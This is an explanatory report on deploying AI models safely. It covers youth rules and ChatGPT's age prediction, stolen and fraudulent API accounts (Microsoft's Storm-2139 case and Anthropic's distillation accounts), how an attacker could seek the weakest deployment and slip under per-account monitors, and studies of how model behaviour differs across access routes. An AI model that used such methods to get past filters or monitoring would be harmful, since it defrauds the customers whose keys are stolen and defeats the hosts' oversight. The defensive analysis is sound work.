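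Two Acts of April 2026 gave ministers ways to close this gap. The Crime and Policing Act lets them make regulations about illegal AI-generated content, as Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act allows new restrictions on children's use of social media, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). But MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) said only that chatbots were "set to be" covered, and Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expected later regulations to supply the details. Until ministers make those regulations, the two Acts give providers of standalone chatbots no new duties towards a 15-year-old. Even then, a rule about illegal content wouldn't necessarily cover legal material unsuitable for children.

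In the EU, chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that authorities also began enforcing the ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The AI Act counts age as a possible vulnerability, so a companion chatbot that used a child's attachment to extract money might break the ban if it caused significant harm. The ban on nudification systems also protects children.

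None of these rules specifies how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. The EU also protects minors through its privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR) and the Digital Services Act. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGPT prepares to predict user age* notes that authorities have been pushing for age verification. Italy is stricter than the EU as a whole, at least for ChatGPT, because users there have to verify their ages.

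### How ChatGPT chooses an account's settings

OpenAI offers the same teen version of ChatGPT in many countries, but it has introduced the parts at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Outside the EU | Age prediction starts rolling out |
| "Coming weeks" after January 20 | EU | Planned start of age prediction |
| August 18 | Worldwide | ChatGPT for Teens starts rolling out |
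| September 8 | Australia | Expected full availability of ChatGPT for Teens |

The January dates come from OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), and the later dates come from MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). Neither source gives a separate date for California or the UK. OpenAI also uses age prediction in Brazil, where it has a separate policy, *Brazil ECA Digital*.

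According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026 the system considered signals such as the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Suppose a 15-year-old signs up and claims to be 19. The decision would go roughly like this:

1. **Location.** If the law in the user's country requires age verification, ChatGPT asks for it and may set a deadline. In Italy, the user may need both a live selfie and a government ID.
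2. **Verified age.** If the user has verified their age, that determines the settings, and OpenAI stops predicting the account's age.
3. **Stated age.** A user who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes into ChatGPT for Teens. This user said 19, so the process continues.
4. **Predicted age.** If the system estimates that the user is under 18, the account moves to the teen version despite the stated age.
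5. **Missing or unclear signals.** OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident or has incomplete information. Otherwise, the user gets the adult version.

The teen version reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous challenges and material that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also says the model shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and get notifications in some high-risk situations, but can't read the conversations.

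These settings already resemble much of California's new law, which also forbids simulated romance and claims of consciousness. The clearest difference is that OpenAI describes break reminders and optional quiet hours, while California will require one-hour and two-hour limits by default. OpenAI could give those limits to teenagers everywhere or only in California, in which case a 15-year-old there would have different daily limits from a 15-year-old elsewhere using the same teen version.

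### When the age or location is wrong

An error can put an adult in the teen version of ChatGPT or a child in the adult version, and ChatGPT's procedures make the first mistake easier to fix. The adult gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and has a reason to respond because verification restores the lost features. A 15-year-old with adult settings may not want the mistake corrected.

When ChatGPT classifies a teenager as having turned 18, the account holder and any linked parent get about a week's notice, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. If the classification is wrong, only the teenager can verify their age, not a parent. Unless the teenager does so, the protections end and the parent loses control of the settings.

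Shared accounts create another gap. If a father verifies his age and then lets his daughter use the account, OpenAI will no longer run the age prediction that might have identified her as a minor. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the teen version also covers only personal plans, so a child who borrows a parent's work account wouldn't get it.

In Italy, ChatGPT users can lose access to their accounts if they miss the age verification deadline. OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* describes recovery through Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's check restores access but doesn't change the account's age status, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* To get the adult settings back, an adult whom ChatGPT had mistaken for a teenager would then have to verify again through Persona, the service OpenAI uses to check selfies and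 IDs.

OpenAI's help pages on age checks don't explain how the company determines an account's country. If it relies on internet addresses, an Italian teenager could avoid the mandatory check by appearing to be elsewhere, just as a user could with Grok's geoblock. Age prediction would still give some protection.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cited a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026 that the system had at times classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder also reported about 100 million underage users a week. Multiplying these figures gives about 12 million minors a week, but the number who get adult settings is probably lower because teenagers who truthfully state their age go straight into the teen version. The error rate may also have changed since then.

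The report gives no rate for adults mistaken for teenagers, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described complaints from such adults. Even a low rate could affect many people. Suppose 1,000 account holders all say they are adults, but 100 are minors. The table compares two hypothetical versions of the system.

| | Lenient system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
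| Minors it misses | 12 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Adults it restricts | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Share of restricted accounts that belong to adults | 34% | 58% |

The cautious system protects eight more minors but restricts 90 more adults. That tradeoff could be worthwhile if the minors would otherwise see instructions for self-harm, but not if they would only see a mild love story. A company could improve the tradeoff by blocking the most dangerous material for everyone and using age prediction only for the rest.

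### Applications built on the API

ChatGPT's age prediction works on consumer plans, and ChatGPT for Teens is a version of the consumer product. A company that builds its own app on OpenAI's API should therefore assume it must check ages, choose teen settings and provide parental controls itself. The model's trained refusals still apply, but they don't reveal a user's age to the app. Researchers have also measured differences in protective behaviour between apps and APIs.

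The legal duties can also fall on businesses that deploy another company's chatbot. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill* notes that these businesses can be operators under SB 243 and advises them to require compliance in their contracts and make sure they can monitor conversations.

Suppose Tarn offers its life insurance customers a friendly wellbeing chatbot that remembers their worries from week to week. Unlike the claims assistant, this would probably count as a companion chatbot in California. Tarn would need a crisis protocol before launching it, and from July 2027 would have to either check users' ages or apply child settings to everyone. A new app has little account history for predicting age, so applying child settings to everyone might be easier at first.

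In the EU, the supervising authority can also depend on which company makes the app. The Commission's AI Office supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, but a national authority would normally supervise another company's app built on the same model.

### One youth standard or local settings

The best argument for a worldwide standard is that a suicidal 15-year-old needs the same help in Milan as in Los Angeles. A company can also test one set of protections more thoroughly than four, and children can't get around a worldwide rule by appearing to be in another country. OpenAI has partly done this by offering one teen version, and its *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* proposes common principles for Europe.

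Age checks are harder to standardize. They can require a face scan or an ID, and age prediction requires analysing how people use the service, including what they discuss. A person asking about an illegal religion or relationship could be in danger if a government obtained a record linking the chat to their ID. OpenAI says Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days and doesn't share them with OpenAI. That reduces the risk, but users still have to trust both companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* warned about chatbot companies' access to this sensitive data and called for rigorous testing and audits of age prediction.

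Family law differs too. The GDPR lets each member state choose an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data. California's rules on parents exempt emancipated minors, who are legally independent. Notifying parents can save a child's life, but it can also put them at risk from an abusive parent, or reveal a gay teenager's sexuality to a family that would punish them for it. A worldwide duty to notify parents would need at least California's exception for serious danger, and someone who understands local child protection services would have to help apply it.

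Companies should therefore apply the content protections and crisis help worldwide, and leave age verification and parental notification to local rules. Chatbots everywhere should at least refuse to encourage self-harm or to engage in sexual roleplay with anyone who may be under 18. Crisis help should go to every user, as California's law already requires, so that it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's age. The phone number still has to match the user's location, since a teenager in Milan can't use a California crisis line.

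## Stolen and fraudulent accounts: how attackers use the weakest deployment

An attacker who steals a company's credentials gets its access to a model, along with any filter exceptions the host has approved for that company. Other attackers open accounts under false identities. In both cases, the host believes it is serving a customer it has accepted, but somebody else is sending the requests.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

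Microsoft accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen API keys to make sexual images on Azure. An API key is a string of characters that an application sends with each request to identify the customer. Anyone who copies the key can make requests at that customer's expense.

Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content, according to its *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), a court paper from February 27. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told the court it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained them all. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a public statement from the same day, mentions credentials members of the group had collected from public sources. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish,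 and thieves run software that searches for them.

Microsoft sorts the members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted them and supplied them to others, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. According to the complaint, the group produced thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who hadn't consented. Microsoft asks, on one of its claims, for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of getting around its protections. For 2,500 acts, that would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

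Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Filings made public on January 10, 2025 showed that the judge had let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reported.

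In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also listed seven users it couldn't yet name. Three of those users got into its systems but apparently didn't make prohibited content, so they may only have wanted free access. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois, at least for now, to avoid complicating any criminal case.

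The complaint's account of what the defendants did remains an allegation, because Microsoft had reported no arrests or final judgment by July 2026. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its operations, records only the seizure of domains for this group. The list includes arrests or prison sentences in some other cases, so it would probably include any in this one.

The seizure unsettled the group. Members blamed one another, and several people Microsoft suspected of belonging to it emailed the company's lawyers to accuse others. One email claimed that a service selling access had more than 3,500 users, but its sender may have been trying to get a rival into trouble.

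Microsoft took much longer to end the abuse than to notice it. According to the complaint, the scheme's communications ran from July 26 to at least September 17, 2024, more than seven weeks. Microsoft says the group would have kept using the stolen credentials if it hadn't cancelled and replaced them. Replacing them closed only the route through Azure, and one defendant had also adapted the tools for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

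### Anthropic's 24,000 fraudulent accounts

In other schemes, the attackers open the accounts themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude so they could improve their own models through distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got around this by using proxy services, which resell access through accounts the services control.

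| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

These figures add up to 16.55 million, which fits Anthropic's total of "over 16 million". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and Just Security, a website on law and national security, give the same total but attribute it to Anthropic, so they don't confirm it independently. Anthropic says other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. That makes the general pattern more credible, but not the exact numbers.

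One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Such networks spread their requests across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Many of the prompts would have looked harmless on their own, so a filter for violence or self-harm wouldn't have stopped them. The safeguard that failed was the rule about who may use Claude and where. Anthropic argues that this is still a safety problem, because a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its model, but a network that can resell Claude access to an AI company can also resell it to criminals.

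### Why an average misleads

An attacker who can reach many deployments has a reason to prefer the one with the weakest filters, but neither case shows attackers doing this. In its complaint, Microsoft accuses Storm-2139 of bypassing filters, not of looking for customers who had loosened them.

Suppose a company has 200 deployments. Of these, 198 block 95% of harmful requests, and two block only 40%. The average is

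(198 × 95% + 2 × 40%) / 200 = 94.45%.

This looks almost as good as 95%. But a weak deployment lets through 60% of harmful requests, compared with 5% elsewhere, which is 12 times as many. If *b(c)* is the share of harmful requests that deployment *c* blocks, an attacker who has found the weakest deployment within reach faces

min *b(c)*, taken over the deployments the attacker can reach.

An average weighted by traffic is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will see harmful output, because they use whichever deployment their application calls. Attackers may instead try several deployments and keep using the one that works.

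Finding a weak deployment by chance is fairly hard. If the attacker tries 20 of the 200 at random, the chance of including at least one of the two weak ones is

1 − (180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 19%.

The two fractions are the chances that each weak deployment is among the 180 the attacker doesn't try. The result rises to 44% if the attacker tries 50 deployments and 75% if they try 100.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can reach every deployment equally easily, chooses at random, recognizes a weak one and can keep going without losing access. The comparison of 60% with 5% also assumes that all the deployments run the same model and that their filters don't change.

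An attacker needs several requests to recognize a weak deployment, because even a strong one lets through one harmful request in 20. Sending ten harmful requests to each of 20 strong deployments would produce about 190 blocks. A defender should notice that many, but only if somebody adds up the blocks across all the deployments.

Account suspension can therefore help a lot, but only if new accounts are hard to get. Suppose the company suspends any account after three blocked requests, counted across all deployments. An attacker who sends one request to each deployment would usually reach only three before losing the account, and the chance of reaching a weak one would fall from 19% to about 3%. With seven accounts, however, the attacker could reach 21 deployments, raising the chance to 20%.

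Limiting what each credential can reach helps even if nobody notices the attacker. If one key opens all 200 deployments, a patient attacker will eventually find the weak ones. If the company divides the deployments into 20 groups of ten and gives each group its own key, a key stolen at random has at most a 10% chance of opening a group with a weak deployment.

The danger is also smaller if the weak deployments run less capable models. Suppose an old model's answers are a tenth as useful to an attacker as a new model's. If 60 of 100 requests to the old model succeeded, they would be about as useful as six successful requests to the new one (60 × 0.1). Sending 100 requests to a strong deployment of the new model would yield five successes, so the attacker would gain little from the weak filter. Running older models would not reduce the danger from misuse they are already good enough for, such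 as writing a threatening letter.

The assumption of random choice may be too optimistic, because careless key management and weak filters probably occur in the same deployments. The Tarn department that abandoned its pilot project two years ago may have left the key in old code and the filter at an old setting. A thief who collects exposed keys would then find weak deployments more often than the 1% expected from random choice in this example.

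### Counting across accounts and hosts

A monitor that looks at one account at a time can miss a large operation. Anthropic's figures give an average of about 690 exchanges per fraudulent account (16.55 million divided by 24,000), which a busy developer could easily send. The number per account must have varied widely, since Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges.

The same problem occurs with harmful requests. Suppose a proxy network has ten accounts on each of three hosts, and each account sends four harmful requests a day. A monitor raises an alert at 50.

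| What the monitor counts | Harmful requests per day | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 4 | No |
| All linked accounts on one host | 40 | No |
| All linked accounts on three hosts | 120 | Yes |

Discovering that the accounts are linked is the difficult part. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot's were harder to connect because they were of several types and used several access routes. The prompts can also reveal a connection, as when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on an otherwise ordinary request to act as an expert data analyst.

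A cloud provider may know who pays for an account, while the developer knows more about how people misuse its model. Both can learn more by pooling what they have. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Useful indicators could include:

- network addresses and payment methods that appear in several fraudulent accounts
- unusual timing or volume
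- a description of a repeated prompt, without customers' conversations
- notice that a particular customer's key has leaked

Pooling signals also spreads mistakes. Students at one university may share a network address, and a reseller may pay for hundreds of legitimate customers with one card. Anthropic noted that one proxy network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. If a host wrongly flagged Tarn's network address and three clouds blocked it automatically, all of Tarn's applications could stop working. Each host should therefore treat a shared signal as a reason to look more closely, and customers need a way to appeal.

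Hosts also have to treat stolen accounts differently from fraudulent ones. Suspending a fraudulent account harms no honest customer. But if a thief uses Tarn's key, suspending Tarn's account stops the claims assistant for every policyholder, when replacing the key would be enough. According to Microsoft's 2025 complaint, the company emails customers after confirming abuse and usually lets them respond. A theft victim might first learn of the problem from that email.

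### Making accounts harder to steal and easier to watch

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. An ordinary API key works until somebody cancels it. If Tarn replaces its keys every 30 days, a key that leaks at a random moment will work for another 15 days on average. Microsoft advises customers to use Entra ID, its identity service, for applications in regular use. Entra ID gives an application a temporary token, usually valid for about an hour. But according to the complaint, keys were still the default for most Azure services in February 2025, so a busy team might never switch.

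Temporary tokens are most useful against accidental leaks, such as a token in published code. They don't help if a thief has broken into the server that requests them, because the thief can then get new ones. Keeping the providers' keys in a gateway also reduces the number of places they can leak from.

Spending alerts work because somebody has to pay for the stolen usage. Microsoft says Storm-2139's victims paid for it from their own Azure balances. Suppose Tarn spends $5,000 a day on models and a thief adds $100. A company-wide alert set at 20% above normal wouldn't be triggered by the extra 2%. If the thief is using the abandoned pilot, which normally costs nothing, an alert on that deployment would trigger within the first few dollars. Tarn should therefore set alerts for each deployment as well as for the total.

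An alert also doesn't stop anything until somebody acts on it. A hard spending limit stops usage automatically, but it could shut down the claims assistant after a storm, when thousands of policyholders file claims at once. Tarn could put hard limits on test deployments and alerts on those that serve customers.

The best way to deal with an unused deployment is to delete it. In the example with 200 deployments, this protects better against a determined attacker than improving all the filters that are already good.

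| Change | Average blocked | Blocked by the weakest deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 40% |
| Improve the 198 strong deployments to 97% | 96.43% | 40% |
| Delete one weak deployment | 94.72% | 40% |
| Delete both weak deployments | 95% | 95% |

A manager who judged the security team by the average safety of its deployments would choose to improve the strong ones. That would protect more ordinary users, but an attacker who had found a weak deployment could still use it just as easily. Deleting the weak deployment would prevent this, and would also disable its key and end its costs. The main risk is that something still depends on it, so Tarn should first check the logs for recent requests and, if it finds any, ask who is making them.

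Fraudulent accounts need checks at sign-up. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories attackers had exploited most often. Each group includes honest applicants with little paperwork to prove who they are, so stricter checks will delay some of them too.

Two cases outside generative AI suggest that cancelling access can reduce abuse without ending it. Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. According to Microsoft, seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, leaving about 40%. In another case, reported by the legal blog internetcases (2026), defendants allegedly created more than 580 fraudulent tenants to get certificates that make software look trustworthy, then sold the certificates to criminals. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025,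 but the blog noted that this hadn't stopped the defendants. In May 2026, Microsoft was still asking a court to help seize their infrastructure.

### Privacy and no-retention contracts

Monitoring is easiest when the host keeps everyone's prompts, but many customers have good reasons to refuse. Tarn's prompts, for example, describe injuries, illnesses and family disputes. Under a no-retention contract, the host doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them, so nobody can later steal them from the host or demand them in a lawsuit.

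As of February 2025, Microsoft stored prompts and outputs from its OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but stored none for approved customers that had turned off abuse monitoring. Microsoft offered this option to customers with sensitive data and a low likelihood of misuse. A hospital might qualify because its own staff are unlikely to misuse the models, but a thief with the hospital's key could still misuse them. Investigators would then have no stored prompts, and the hospital would find it harder to prove which requests weren't its own.

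A host can still detect some misuse without keeping the text of requests. It can run a classifier on each request as it arrives and keep only the number of violations. It can also keep metadata, which is information about a request other than its content, such as the time, the network address and the key. Anthropic relied heavily on metadata, including network addresses, to identify the three companies, so a no-retention contract that permits metadata needn't prevent this kind of detection. Such a contract would make repeated prompts harder to find, unless the host compared prompts before deleting them.

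Metadata can reveal who users are, though. Anthropic used it to trace accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and to match others with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The same methods could identify a whistleblower, or an employee who asks a company chatbot about depression every night. Contracts should limit how long a host keeps metadata, what it may use the data for, and which signals it may share with other hosts. Sharing a list of addresses linked to fraud is much easier to justify than sharing a record of everyone who used the service.

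Alternatively, the customer could keep the full logs in its own cloud and give investigators access only after a suspected theft. This works for a victim such as Tarn, which has good reason to cooperate, but not for a fraudulent account, whose owner would delete the logs. Hosts should therefore offer no-retention contracts only to customers whose identity they have verified, and could require those customers to use short-lived credentials and spending alerts in return.

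## Studies that compare the same models through different access routes

Foundry's compliance scan checks a deployment's settings but not its answers. Researchers have compared answers by sending the same requests through several routes, more carefully than journalists could with Grok's apps. The researchers' studies found differences between routes, but some of them changed the model as well as the route.

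### An injured user on three routes

*Not the Same Protector*, a study from August 2026, tested how models respond to a distressed person who may be hurt. The researchers wrote an account of about 120 words in which an argument over a borrowed item turns physical and the speaker is injured. They gave it to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok through each company's voice app, text app and API, 30 times for each combination.

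The researchers recorded whether each reply told the person to get medical care and whether it asked if they were safe or hurt. Under UK clinical guidance, anyone with concerns after a head injury should seek medical advice, so failing to tell the person to get care is a lapse. The table shows how many of the 30 replies did each.

| Model | Medical directive: API | Voice app | Text app | Safety question: API | Voice app | Text app |
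|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All four models gave fewer medical directives by voice. For Claude and Gemini individually, this could be chance, since a difference as large as 30 versus 25 would arise about one time in 20 if the routes were equivalent. The drops for GPT and Grok are much too large to be chance. Shorter spoken replies don't fully explain the pattern, because GPT's typical reply was about as long by voice (113 words) as in text (118), yet nine of its 30 spoken replies left out the directive.

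The API results look even more worrying, because none of the 120 replies asked about the person's safety. But the API and the apps used different models, which is the study's main weakness.

| Company | API | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5, with a transcript and acoustic data | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| OpenAI | gpt-audio-1.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
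| xAI | grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 | Grok 4.5 |

Gemini asked a safety question 28 times in the text app and never through the API, but the difference may come from the model rather than the access route. Only Claude had the same model name on both routes. Anthropic's API didn't accept audio, so the researchers sent Claude a transcript of the plea for help, with measurements of the speaker's pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. This unusual format may have changed Claude's answer.

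The study also had smaller problems. The researchers collected GPT's app replies through Work, a version of ChatGPT for tasks, instead of the ordinary chat. Eight of GPT's 30 API replies hit a length limit, which could have cut off a question at the end. The comparison between the voice and text apps is fairer because the study lists the same model for both, but it still rests on a single story.

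The direction of the difference also varied by model. Claude advised the person to keep away from the other party in 22 API replies but only three in the text app. The other three models gave this advice far more often in the text app. Tarn therefore couldn't predict how an app would behave by testing its models through the API and applying a standard correction.

### ChatGPT and the API on the same questions

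Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, came closer to holding the model constant. They compared GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website with the version that OpenAI offers under the same name through its API. They used 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, which measures social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. On each route, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without it, which gave 4,812 responses in total.

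In the table, a question counts as inconsistent if its three runs didn't all produce the same answer.

| Test and route | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Inconsistent without search | Inconsistent with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, API | 81.9% | 77.8% | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| BBQ, ChatGPT | 79.1% | 75.9% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, API | 88.5% | 80.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| SafetyBench, ChatGPT | 85.9% | 84.4% | 12.3% | 8.4% |

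Without search, ChatGPT was slightly less accurate on both tests, though the difference on BBQ could be chance. Turning on search made every score worse and put ChatGPT ahead on SafetyBench. A company that compared the routes with search off would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about an application that uses search.

The model declined to choose any of the options in only six responses, all on BBQ without search. These came from four questions, and on three of them the model refused in just one run on a given route. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if people can get past it by asking again. The warning is fair, but six refusals are too few to show how often this happens. Refusing also wasn't necessarily the right response, because each question had an option such as "can't be determined".

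### Separating a real difference from chance

Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers even on the same route. If a prompt gets a "yes" through the API and a "no" through ChatGPT, the difference may be due to chance. Researchers can measure this random variation by running each prompt several times on each route.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the API answers "yes" with probability *p* and ChatGPT with probability *q*. The chance that two runs disagree is

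- 2*p*(1 − *p*) for two API runs,
- 2*q*(1 − *q*) for two ChatGPT runs,
- *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) for one run on each route.

Subtracting the average of the first two lines from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero if both routes produce "yes" equally often, however much each route's answers vary. If answers differ more between routes than they do on average within them, that is therefore evidence of a real difference, provided there are enough questions to rule out chance.

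These are the rates that Encarnación and colleagues found without search:

| Pair of runs | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Two API runs | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Two ChatGPT runs | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| One run on each route | 13.0% | 10.3% |

On BBQ, disagreement within a route averages 9.45%, so the route accounts for only about 3.6 of the 13 percentage points of disagreement seen across routes. On SafetyBench, it accounts for about four of the 10.3 points. The difference is real, because cross-route pairs had about 50% higher odds of disagreeing than within-route pairs in a statistical model that combined all the conditions. But a researcher who asked each question only once per route would have seen 13% disagreement on BBQ and might have attributed all of it to the route.

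### Why multiple-choice scores say little about blocking

One yes-or-no question in SafetyBench shows a paragraph and asks whether its author is biased. A correct answer shows that the model can recognize bias, but not that it would refuse to write a biased paragraph or that a filter would block one. The question is harmless, so a working guardrail should let it through. In 2,436 SafetyBench responses, the model never declined to answer.

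Tarn's claims assistant could therefore get the same SafetyBench score on Azure, where it has a violence filter, as on Bedrock, where it has none. Encarnación and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not reveal differences in moderation between the routes. Their results show that the route affects answers, but to test a filter, Tarn has to send requests that the filter should block.

### More models and longer conversations

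*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest API models between March and May 2026. Across nine tests, accuracy was higher through the API for all seven versions, by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

Which route scores better can still vary from test to test. On BBQ, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Instant did better in ChatGPT (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%), while Encarnación and colleagues found the opposite with the same model and test. The two teams drew different samples of questions, and one used business accounts while the other didn't log in. Since two careful studies disagree about which route is better, Tarn shouldn't rely on either to predict its own results.

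Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the apps by adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts. This made the API's answers about as variable as the apps', but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points for the five models they tested this way. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, but a company that wants to know how an app behaves still has to test the app.

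Multiple-choice tests also miss problems that develop over a conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT with the API models that OpenAI offered for studying ChatGPT's behaviour. GPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. The difference was smaller and reversed for GPT-5, which behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT.

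A company's own app, where it adds protections, is the safer route for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports that seven models scored as less hostile on psychological questionnaires through the API than in their apps, though such scores are weak evidence of how a model treats people.

### Checking which model a reseller serves

Some companies resell access to other companies' models. A reseller can save money by advertising an expensive model and sending requests to a cheap one, and the customer sees only the answers. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, developed a test for this that uses obscure facts, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical:

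1. They ask the official endpoint many such questions and keep those it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Repeated mistakes are useful because another model is unlikely to make the same ones.
2. They ask the official endpoint again to see how often it departs from its own earlier answers, and calculate a cautious upper limit *p*₀ for that rate.
3. They put the questions to the reseller's endpoint and count the answers that differ. If *k* of *n* answers differ, they flag the endpoint when the chance of *k* or more differences at rate *p*₀ is below 5%.

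With 200 questions and a *p*₀ of 4%, for example, the genuine model should give at most about eight different answers on average, so the test would flag an endpoint that gave 30. In controlled trials with 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions that a reseller might profit from and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine endpoints.

Fang and colleagues then tested 42 endpoints on 11 resellers' platforms and flagged 12 as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the audit. If all 42 had been genuine, a test at the 5% significance level should have flagged no more than about two on average.

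A flag doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model, since a hidden system prompt or an added search tool could change the answers too. At least two flagged endpoints were close to the cutoff, but others were far beyond it. On one platform, the endpoint sold as Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different answers from the official endpoint on 43.8% of the questions, compared with 1.3% when the official endpoint answered them again. Ordinary differences in hosting probably don't explain that gap, because Fang and colleagues also tested Sonnet through five established providers and flagged none of them.

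Substitution is harder to detect when only some requests go to a different model. In simulations, two rounds of questions reliably detected a cheaper or comparable model only once its share of requests reached a threshold, which ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the pair of models.

An endpoint that passes may still lack safeguards, because the test covers factual knowledge, not refusals or filters. If an endpoint fails, the developer's safety results for the advertised model may not apply to it. The test is cheap enough to repeat often. One check of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the study, cost about $0.67, excluding question preparation. Tarn could use the test on software vendors that let customers send their own prompts, and on its own deployments, because their names don't show which model they run.

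### A comparison that changed the model and the host together

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, sent 300 parents' health questions to three models and concluded that safety patterns were independent of the platform. The study can't support that conclusion, because no model ran on both platforms.

| | Groq | Hugging Face |
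|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tested | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B | Not tested | Tested |

The smaller Llama model on Groq and Mistral on Hugging Face got nearly the same average safety score, 10.36 and 10.39 out of 15. The hosts may have made no difference, or a difference between the hosts may have offset a difference between the models. Testing even one model on both hosts would have given direct evidence of the hosts' effect.

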